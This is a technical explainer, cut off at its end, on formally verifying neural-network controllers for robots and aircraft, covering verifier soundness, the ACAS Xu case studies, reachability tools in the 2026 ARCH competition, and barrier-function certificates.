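The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 problems. It solved only 38 of 60 in another benchmark, which uses classifiers of small images and deliberately includes hard cases. The designers drew those cases from 60,000 properties, 5% of which α,β-CROWN had failed to finish within 1,000 seconds each.

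The size of the box matters too. The MetaRoom benchmark covers cameras on indoor robots and includes networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. The task is to determine whether the network still recognises an object after the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such a small movement doesn't cover the ordinary vibration of a moving robot.

An assessor should also try more than one tool. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* found that the leading verifiers of around 2022 complemented each other. In one category of that year's competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other didn't.

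### Can the verifier be trusted?

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. A false counterexample is mainly a nuisance, because anyone can expose it by running the network on that input. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 wrong answers in 2026, and its developer says a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples contributed to its poor result. A false proof is much more dangerous, and the competition detects one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the answer is known in advance.

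Some benchmarks therefore have known answers. Half of Manino's 100 logic puzzles have a solution. In the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, every problem had a counterexample that common search methods were unlikely to find, so a tool that reported a proof was probably faulty. A tool that passes such tests may still have a bug that appears only with other networks.

Rounding causes subtler errors. Most proof methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on each.

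In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples were valid, so more claims of proof counted as wrong. NNV's wrong answers rose from 0 to 19, CORA's from 2 to 20 and SobolBox's from 55 to 437. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its claims of proof are unsound.

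Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property, with no tolerance, when the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, both tools keep their points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle borderline cases, because their reference calculation also rounds. An assessor can avoid most such cases by proving a slightly stronger property, such as F > 0.001 instead of F > 0, if rounding errors on the robot's computer are much smaller than 0.001. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds allow for rounding when the tool runs on an ordinary processor.

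The best protection against bugs would be a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For f, such a proof is short:

- In the case x ≤ 0, a counterexample would need −0.5x + 0.1 ≤ 0. Adding half of the inequality x ≤ 0 gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false.
- In the case x ≥ 0, a counterexample would need 0.5x + 0.1 ≤ 0. Adding half of the inequality −x ≤ 0 again gives 0.1 ≤ 0.

The proof consists of the split at zero and the multiplier 0.5 for each case. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole interval and then add up the inequalities, using exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, since a wrong one would leave an x term uncancelled and the check would fail.

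Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, though its organisers call this a long-term goal. One obstacle is the size of the proofs. Each needs an entry for every case, and a difficult property can take many thousands.

Checkable proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and describe it as "vibe-coded". The competition found no wrong answers from it, but an assessor relying on its proofs could review a short checker much more easily than the tool itself.

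Even a perfect checker confirms only that the network in the ONNX file has the property specified in the VNN-LIB file. Developers often round a network's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs faster on a robot's computer. The rounded version is a different network, so the assessor has to verify it separately or prove that its outputs stay close enough to the original's.

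## Why does a proof about the network not show that the robot is safe?

A network verifier proves a statement about the network, but a safety claim is about a robot that moves. The two statements have different forms:

- Open-loop property: for every input in this set, the network's output is acceptable.
- Closed-loop property: from every starting state in this set, the robot never reaches an unsafe state.

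An open-loop property concerns a single computation by the network. A closed-loop proof also needs the plant's equations and has to follow the loop over time. It must account for delays, such as the time a brake takes to act, and disturbances, such as sensor errors. It must also define "unsafe" in terms of states, such as a distance of zero, rather than commands.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, write one step of the control loop as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(o(xₜ))), where o turns the state into what the network observes. To bound the next state, they need bounds on the plant f, the policy π and the observation o, but a network verifier bounds only π.

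### The braking robot at 3 m/s

Suppose a verifier has proved that the braking robot's network commands full braking for every reading from 0 to 1 m. If the robot approaches the obstacle at 3 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 m to stop. The network does not start braking until a reading is 1 m or less, so even if braking starts at exactly 1 m, the robot hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s. The proof is correct, because the network brakes whenever the property requires it to. Checking more inputs would not have revealed the problem, because the network doesn't receive the speed, so no property of its inputs and outputs can include it.

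If braking always started at exactly 1 m, the robot would stop in time at any speed below 2 m/s, because its stopping distance, v²/4, would be less than 1 m. But the network gets a reading only every 0.1 s, so the robot may be just over 1 m away at one reading and travel another 0.1v before the next. The total distance, 0.1v + v²/4, must not exceed 1 m, which lowers the speed limit to about 1.8 m/s.

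Between the two limits, the outcome depends on where the robot is when it takes each reading. At 1.9 m/s, a robot that starts 3.00 m away begins braking at 0.91 m and stops less than 1 cm from the obstacle. One that starts 2.95 m away begins braking at 0.86 m and hits the obstacle.

Further delays and disturbances lower the limit again. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

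| Change to the model | Highest safe approach speed |
|---|---|
| None: continuous readings, exact sensor, immediate braking | 2.00 m/s |
| The network gets a reading every 0.1 s | 1.81 m/s |
| The brake acts 0.1 s late | 1.64 m/s |
| The sensor may overstate the distance by up to 0.1 m | 1.54 m/s |
| The floor allows braking at only 1.5 m/s² | 1.37 m/s |

The network and its proved property are the same in every row.

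A robot can also be safe when its network violates the property. At 0.5 m/s, the braking robot stops within about 6 cm, so a network that waited until the robot was 0.5 m from an obstacle to brake would violate the property without causing a collision.

### What the 2017 proofs about ACAS Xu covered

The best-known example of this gap involves prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises turns, whereas the ACAS X prototypes described earlier advised climbs and descents. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of over 2 GB. Because this much memory is a concern in certified aircraft hardware, researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to replace the table.

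Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

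Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
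| The same, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four rules for particular situations, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | All proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

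The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score after a turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation of the last property was a real defect. It confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it.

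The proof that looks most relevant to avoiding collisions, the one for an approaching intruder, covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, and passing within 500 feet counts as a near-collision. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn therefore comes too late, just as braking at 1 m does for a robot moving at 3 m/s.

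Katz and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that the system avoids collisions. They suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of aircraft motion to check whether following the networks' advisories prevents collisions. They also acknowledged that their solver wasn't guaranteed to be sound because it used floating-point arithmetic.

Kaulen and colleagues still use these aircraft networks and properties in VNN-COMP, where the best tools now solve every problem based on them. The answers concern single computations by a network, so they don't show whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids the intruder.

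### The same networks in a closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the collision avoidance system is safe under nearly ideal conditions. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the unmanned aircraft also flies at constant speed and carries out each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would face worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

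The method rounds the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading to a grid before each run of the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so the tool can run the network on each input it needs to check instead of analysing the ReLUs. This works for a network of any size or type, but only if the network has few input variables.

The search runs backwards from near-collisions, which Bak and Tran define as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. They divided the near-collision states into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, the tool computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads into the set, then repeats the step. If no earlier states remain, the aircraft cannot reach that set from outside. If the search reaches a distance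 of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system isn't yet active, it has found a path from a normal starting state to a near-collision.

Such a path is a failure of the rounded system, but the original system may behave differently, so Bak and Tran replayed each path on the original networks. When the original system avoided the near-collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

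The attempted proof failed within a minute, and the failures also occurred with the original networks. In one failure, the system advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the unmanned aircraft was too slow to get away. A longer range might fix this.

Another failure is more worrying because the near-collision would not have happened without the system. An intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approached from behind, while the unmanned aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving away from the intruder's path. The system advised 47 weak right turns in a row, then several more right turns, which brought the aircraft back into the path and to within 254 feet of the intruder. No single advisory caused this, since one weak turn changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees.

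In a third case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

They then tried to prove safety for a smaller operating domain. The proof succeeded for an unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. They found another failure in the original networks at speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

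The successful proof covers only the rounded system, so an engineer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The proof also checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

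For comparison, they also ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulations also missed whole regions of failures. In the same-altitude failures they found, the unmanned aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882.

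Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions in particular encounters.

These networks were early prototypes, so their failures are not evidence about any collision-avoidance system in service. The analysis also does not show that replacing the table with networks caused the failures, because Bak and Tran did not test the table in the same encounters.

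### One network, two outcomes

Two results from the 2026 ARCH competition's category for closed loops with neural-network controllers show how much depends on the rest of the loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this category as complementary to VNN-COMP's open-loop problems.

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the intruder aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. For most advisories, the pilot can choose among several accelerations. Some tools cannot handle all these choices efficiently, so they model a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration or one who always chooses the worst, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

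When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the requirement for the middle acceleration and refute it for the worst. The margin is small. Suppose the intruder starts 129 feet below and the system tells the pilot to stop descending from the first second. With the middle acceleration of 9.4 feet per second squared, the gap shrinks to 111 and then 103 feet before it widens. With the weakest permitted acceleration, 8.05 feet per second squared, it shrinks to 111, 100.1 and then 98 feet.

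The safe and unsafe cases use identical networks, so no property of the networks alone could distinguish the two cases. The proof also covers only a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration. The failure violates the benchmark's rule but is not yet a near-collision, because the aircraft are still more than 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

The other benchmark is an inverted pendulum that starts tilted by 1.0 to 1.175 radians. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, the tilt must be between 0 and 1 radian. The network reads the state every 0.05 s and holds its torque until the next reading. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach model this timing, and all three prove the requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, can model only a network that updates its torque continuously. With continuous updates, the requirement is false, because a pendulum that starts with the largest tilt and speed is still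 tilted more than 1 radian after half a second.

Periodic readings make the braking robot less safe but help the pendulum, possibly because between readings the network holds a stronger torque, computed for a larger tilt, while the pendulum is already swinging back. Assuming continuous control can therefore make a robot look either safer or less safe than it is, so an assessor has to model the timing that the robot actually uses.

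### What network proofs are good for

Network proofs are still worth having. They are cheap for small networks, and they can find real defects, such as the wrong advisory after "weak left". They can also serve as a premise in a closed-loop proof. Suppose the braking robot has an exact sensor and an immediate brake, and starts at least 1 m from the obstacle at no more than 1.8 m/s. The argument then has four steps:

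1. The robot travels at most 0.18 m between readings, so the first reading of 1 m or less comes when it is still more than 0.82 m away.
2. The network commands full braking at that reading, as the verifier proved.
3. The distance never increases, so every later reading is also 1 m or less and the robot keeps braking.
4. The robot stops within 0.81 m, before it reaches the obstacle.

The only fact about the network that the safety argument uses is the property the verifier proved. The rest of the argument is about the plant (the physical system being controlled) and would hold for any other network with the same property.

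An assessor can also start with the plant and derive the property the network needs. At 3 m/s the robot may travel 0.3 m before the next reading and then needs 2.25 m to stop, so the network must brake at every reading of 2.55 m or less. A verifier would quickly refute this property, because the network lets the robot keep driving at a reading of 2 m. The same kind of open-loop check would therefore have found the danger if the assessor had derived the property from the stopping distance.

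*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) develops this approach for more complex systems. It uses a separate proof about the plant to establish which commands are safe in each state, then verifies that the network issues only those commands. The result holds for unlimited time, and the verifier doesn't have to analyse the plant's motion together with the network.

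A proof about the network alone can show that the robot is safe only if someone has worked out which commands are safe. Researchers did this for ACAS X and found that the originally proposed design was unsafe, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would have had the same faults. Without a known set of safe commands, a tool has to analyse the network and the plant together.

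## How can a tool bound every state the robot may reach?

When nobody has worked out in advance which commands are safe, a tool can compute which states the commands may take the robot to. Control engineers call this reachability analysis. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, starting from a given set of states. If no reachable set up to a certain time includes an unsafe state, the modelled robot is safe until then.

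The exact set of states a robot can reach is usually too hard to compute, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe state, the robot can't reach one. If it does contain one, the robot may still be unable to reach it, so the result doesn't prove that the robot is safe or that it can fail.

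### One control period at a time

Forward reachability repeats four steps for each control period:

1. Enclose all possible states at the start of the period in a set.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue for states in that set.
3. Push the set through the plant's equations, allowing every command within those bounds, to get a set that contains every possible state at the next reading.
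4. Check the result against the unsafe states, then use it as the starting set for the next period.

Tools that model continuous time also enclose the states between readings, so the robot can't pass through an unsafe state unnoticed.

Suppose the braking robot starts 1.2 to 1.4 m away and approaches at 1.7 m/s, with an exact sensor and an immediate brake. It travels 0.17 m between readings. At the second reading it is 1.03 to 1.23 m away, so the network still lets it drive. At the third it is 0.86 to 1.06 m away. The network brakes only at 1 m or less, so the robot could either brake or drive on, and a simple tool records only that the braking is somewhere between none and full.

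With that range of commands, the robot is 0.69 to 0.90 m from the obstacle at the fourth reading and moving at 1.5 to 1.7 m/s. In the worst combination, 0.69 m at 1.7 m/s, the robot would need 0.72 m to stop, so the tool can't rule out a collision. But this combination can't occur, because a robot at 0.69 m was at 0.86 m or less one reading earlier, and the network would have braked there. The robot actually always stops at least 0.1 m from the obstacle.

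Splitting the starting set removes the false alarm. For starting distances from 1.2 to 1.3 m, the robot always brakes at the third reading and stops with at least 0.14 m to spare. For those from 1.3 to 1.4 m, the command is still uncertain at the third reading, but the worst combination of distance and speed is now 0.79 m at 1.7 m/s, which leaves 0.07 m to spare. The two results together prove that the robot is safe wherever it starts in the set.

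### Why errors grow

The tool raised the false alarm because it lost track of which distances go with which commands. Over many control periods, this kind of error can make the computed set useless.

Suppose a system has a single state x and follows the rule x' = x + 0.1u, where x' is the next state and u = −5x is the controller's command. If x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−5, 5] and 0.1u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the ranges of x and 0.1u puts x' in [−1.5, 1.5], so the computed range grows by half at every step. But substituting the command into the rule gives x' = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the controller halves the state at every step and the true range of x' is [−0.5, 0.5].

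After ten steps, the computed set is about 58 times as wide as the starting set, although the true set has shrunk to about 0.001 times the starting width. A tool working this way would report that a very stable system might end up almost anywhere.

The shape of the set can cause a similar problem even when the tool handles the commands perfectly. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool stores only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The smallest upright box that contains a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so the box grows by that factor at every step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Manganaris and colleagues name it, along with the use of boxes, as a main reason why early tools for neural-network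 controllers produced such loose results.

### Better descriptions of the set

Zonotopes, which some network verifiers also use, solve both problems for linear systems. A zonotope expresses every quantity in terms of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the first example, x is an unknown e, the command is −5e, and the next state is e − 0.5e = 0.5e, which is exact. A zonotope can also be a tilted square, so the rotating system doesn't need a larger set.

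A real network isn't linear, but a tool can use the method of α,β-CROWN to bound it between two linear functions of the state. If the bounds place the command within 0.5 of −5x, the next state lies within 0.05 of 0.5x. After ten steps the computed range is about [−0.1, 0.1], a hundred times wider than without the approximation error. The range no longer grows, though, because the tool has bounded the network and the plant jointly. If the tool recorded only the range of commands, it would lose the controller's steadying effect.

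Plants are often nonlinear too. Suppose a wheeled robot drives 10 m in a straight line, but its heading θ is uncertain by 0.5 radians either way. Its possible end positions form an arc whose middle is 10 m ahead and whose ends are 8.8 m ahead and 4.8 m to either side. A zonotope is convex, so one that encloses the arc must also contain the midpoint between its ends. That point is 8.8 m straight ahead, 1.2 m from the nearest possible end position.

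A Taylor model follows the curve more closely by describing each quantity as a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. Here the distance ahead is 10 cos θ, which the Taylor model replaces with 10 − 5θ² plus an error between 0 and 0.026 m. Polynomial zonotopes similarly extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the unknowns, so they can also describe curved sets. Both are more accurate than boxes but slower to compute with, and tools must occasionally simplify them, which adds error.

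Another remedy is to analyse several control periods at once. The tool combines the constraints for, say, ten periods and has a solver find the lowest and highest value that each state variable can take at the end. This loses less information because the tool doesn't have to enclose the intermediate states in boxes. However, every period adds another copy of the network, which makes the problem larger and adds more on/off cases.

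A tool that keeps every on/off case can compute the reachable set exactly for some systems. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this for networks that carry memory from one step to the next. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which add a variable that can only be −1 or 1 for each ReLU that could be either on or off.

To limit computation, the user sets how many ReLUs the method treats exactly. For each of the others, the method replaces the ReLU's bent line with the triangle that encloses it. The triangle's area measures how much precision this may lose. The area is 0.5 for a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1, but 0.05 if the input ranges from −0.1 to 1. The method treats the ReLUs with the largest triangles exactly. Raising the limit never enlarges the reachable set it computes.

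In Zhang and Xu's method, the plant is also a trained network, so the result is exact only for that network, not for the physical system it imitates. One of their examples uses a very small network, with ten hidden neurons, to imitate a controlled mass moving along a line.

### Working backwards

Backward reachability starts from a target set, such as the unsafe states, and computes which earlier states can lead there. Bak and Tran used it to search for aircraft near-collisions. A backward analysis shows which starting states are safe and which may not be, so an operator could use it to decide where the robot may start. A forward analysis covers only the starting set it was given.

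Going backwards through a network, from command to state, is harder than going forwards. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so many different states can lead to the same command.

A state may lead to the target under some disturbances but not others. Suppose the next state is x' = 0.5x + w, where w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is the interval [−0.2, 0.2]. The next state may be in the target for any x in [−0.6, 0.6], but it is guaranteed to be there only for x in [−0.2, 0.2].

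If the target is unsafe, the assessor needs the "may" set, and an over-approximation is sound because it only rules out too many states. If the target is a goal the robot must reach, the assessor needs the "must" set. The tool has to under-approximate this set, because an over-approximation would include states from which the robot can miss the goal.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an older approach, treats the problem as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. It computes a value for each state that shows which side wins from there. These values are usually stored on a grid. With 100 points per state variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million points, and a quadrotor model with twelve needs 10²⁴. Manganaris and colleagues describe newer methods that handle larger systems by training a neural network to approximate the values, but the approximation isn't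 a proof unless somebody checks it separately.

### Combining both directions

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine the two directions so that neither has to cover the whole run. FABRIC computes forward sets for most of the control periods and backward sets for the last few. The robot avoids the unsafe states if two conditions hold:

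- None of the forward sets contains an unsafe state.
- The last forward set doesn't overlap any state from which the robot may become unsafe in the remaining periods.

The tool proves that the robot reaches its goal by showing that the last forward set lies entirely inside the "must" set of the goal.

For the "may" set, the tool first assumes that the previous state could be anywhere in the operating domain. It bounds the plant and the network over that domain, then uses a solver to find the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the target is reachable. These limits form a smaller box, where the bounds on the plant and the network are tighter, so the tool repeats the calculation there until the box stops shrinking much. On a model of a rotating aircraft, this refinement made the final set about 200 times smaller by volume.

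For the "must" set, the most successful variant samples states, keeps those from which the robot is certain to reach the target, and fits a large box among them. Because sampling leaves the states between the samples unchecked, the tool then runs a forward analysis from the whole box and accepts the box only if every resulting state lies in the target. BURNS, the earlier tool that Akinwande and colleagues used for comparison, found larger sets on the easiest system but no usable set on the two harder ones.

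The table shows computing times in seconds for the middle-sized of three controllers. TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight, and the unicycle is a simplified car.

| System | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Rotating aircraft | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

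One forward analysis checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. The two FABRIC runs together take less than half as long as the forward analysis on the unicycle, but almost twice as long on the aircraft and over seven times as long on TORA. FABRIC is most useful when only one property matters. The results also depend on how the user divides the periods between the two directions. For the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues computed 47 of the 50 periods forwards and only three backwards, and they leave finding the best division to future work.

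Like Bak and Tran's proof, FABRIC checks for unsafe states only at the end of each step, so it could miss a collision between steps.

### The 2026 competition

The ARCH competition's category for neural-network controllers is the best available record of what reachability tools can do. Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. The tools differ mainly in how they describe sets:

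- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and splits the starting set when the result is too loose.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax uses linear bounds on the network with boxes or other flat-sided sets. As in the pendulum benchmark, it assumes that the network updates its commands continuously.

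The table shows how long each tool took to complete a proof in six of the 12 benchmarks. A dash means no reported result. immrax has reported results for five of the 12, but cruise control is the only one of those five in the table. Its proof took 0.1 s.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance when the car in front slows | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
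| Unicycle: reach a small goal region | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller: stay within limits | No answer | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold an altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | No answer |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 227 s, smaller starting set | No answer | – |
| Spacecraft docking: keep below a speed limit | No answer | – | No answer |

No tool did best on every problem. CORA proved the quadrotor requirement about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. On the double pendulum, CORA produced no answer, while CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 pieces.

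The quadrotor starts within 0.4 m of a given position and at a speed of up to 0.4 m/s in each direction, and it has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m. JuliaReach could prove this only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six position and velocity variables, which is a trillionth of the original volume. Its simulations suggested that the controller works from the full set, so the proof probably failed because the tool is imprecise, not because the controller is faulty.

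CORA's proof for CartPole has a similar restriction. It covers a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of four variables, or about 2.6% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the fast control loop makes this benchmark hard. Each time the tool bounds the network's output, it adds some error to the next bound. The network issues a command every 0.02 s for ten seconds, so the tool has to do this 500 times, compared with 50 times for the quadrotor.

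Nobody has solved the docking benchmark, in which one spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear specification in the competition.

The thin margin probably also adds to the difficulty. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the spacecraft may be moving at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an over-approximation that adds 2% to that speed exceeds the limit. JuliaReach proved the requirement when it halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

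The tools can also prove that a controller fails. An ordinary simulation isn't quite proof, because it rounds numbers and approximates the motion between steps. CORA and JuliaReach compute a reachable set around a single failing run. If that whole set violates the requirement, these errors can't explain the failure. In the airplane benchmark, a run that started with every variable at its highest value drifted too far sideways within 0.7 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all reported that this controller fails.

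### How far this is from a working robot

Progress since 2025 has been mostly in speed. The competition used the same 12 benchmarks and the same hardware in both years, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of proved, refuted and unresolved problems is essentially unchanged. After JuliaReach's developers rewrote part of its software, its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and its time for one of the TORA problems fell from 232 seconds to 66.

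The controllers are small, with at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Even the TurtleBot3 policy, with its 26 inputs, would be outside the range tested. VNN-COMP's tools handle far larger networks, but they bound a network's outputs only once, while a closed-loop tool has to bound them at every control period and account for the plant as well. Manganaris and colleagues find that these methods have succeeded mainly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

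The starting sets are small as well. The unicycle starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians and its speed to within 0.01 units. If the units are metres, covering every position and heading in a 10 by 10 m room would take about 25 million such sets, and that is for one narrow range of speeds. CORA takes 8 seconds per set, so checking them all would take more than six years on one server. Larger sets would reduce the number, but the quadrotor and CartPole results show that a proof can fail when the starting set grows.

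An assessor also can't simply give the same problem to several tools, because closed-loop problems have no common file format like VNN-LIB. The networks come as ONNX files, but the organisers share the plant's equations as program code, such as MATLAB functions, and the specification as plain text, which can be misunderstood. For the attitude-control benchmark, which concerns a rotating rigid body, the stated aim is to show that the requirement does *not* hold, but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that it does. For immrax, the results table records a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

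Sasaki and colleagues propose a standard format that would also record how the controller and plant are connected and how often the network runs. It would need to record the time limit too, because each of these proofs covers only a fixed period, such as 1 s for the double pendulum, 5 s for a car keeping a safe distance, or 20 s for one of the TORA problems.

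## How can safety be proved for unlimited time, and can training make the proof easier?

A reachability proof gets harder with each additional control period. To cover unlimited time, engineers use a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. If that number meets certain conditions over one step from every state in a region, the modelled robot stays safe however long it runs. A tool then only has to check single steps rather than whole runs.

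### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is zero or positive at the states the proof covers and negative elsewhere. It has to meet three conditions:

- h is at least zero at every starting state.
- h is negative at every unsafe state.
- The closed loop never moves from a state where h is at least zero to one where h is negative.

In discrete time, the last condition means that if h ≥ 0 now, then h ≥ 0 at the next step. The robot starts with h ≥ 0, so by induction h ≥ 0 at every later step. Continuous time has no next step, so the usual condition limits how fast h may fall by requiring its rate of change to be at least −αh, for some positive constant α. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. At worst h decays exponentially, so it never drops below zero.

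For the braking robot, a suitable function is h = d − v²/4, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. It equals the gap that would remain if the robot braked fully now. Under full braking, d shrinks at the rate v and v²/4 changes at the rate (v/2) × (−2) = −v, so h stays constant. A robot that brakes fully while h is at least zero therefore never runs past the obstacle's surface. If h is exactly zero, the robot stops just touching the obstacle, so an assessor who wants a 1 cm gap subtracts 0.01 from h.

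While the robot cruises, v is constant and h falls at the rate v. At 3 m/s, h reaches 0 at 2.25 m. The network doesn't brake until 1 m, so the robot is still cruising at 2.25 m, where h becomes negative and the certificate fails. At 1 m, h is −1.25, and braking can only keep it at that value.

The certificate holds at speeds up to 1.8 m/s, even with readings only every 0.1 s. If a reading is above 1 m, h is more than 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and driving on for 0.1 s lowers it by at most 0.18, so h stays positive. If the reading is 1 m or less, the network brakes and h doesn't change. The proof covers every starting distance for which h ≥ 0. A reachability tool would need to compute about 550 control periods just to follow a robot from 100 m away to the point where it brakes.

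A failed check doesn't always mean the controller is unsafe. Suppose the assessor had chosen h = d − v²/2, which allows twice the necessary stopping distance. At 1.8 m/s the boundary would lie at 1.62 m, where the network is still cruising, so the check would fail although the robot is safe. The failure at 3 m/s is different because a robot with d − v²/4 below zero can't avoid the obstacle whatever its controller does.

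Engineers also use control barrier functions, which meet a weaker condition that at every state with h ≥ 0, some permitted command keeps h from falling too fast. The function d − v²/4 meets this condition even at 3 m/s, since braking at 2.25 m would work, but the network doesn't issue that command. A verified control barrier function is therefore not evidence that a particular policy is safe, though engineers can use one to filter a policy's commands while the robot runs. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports checking neural-network control barrier functions much larger than earlier constraint solvers could handle.

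### Lyapunov functions

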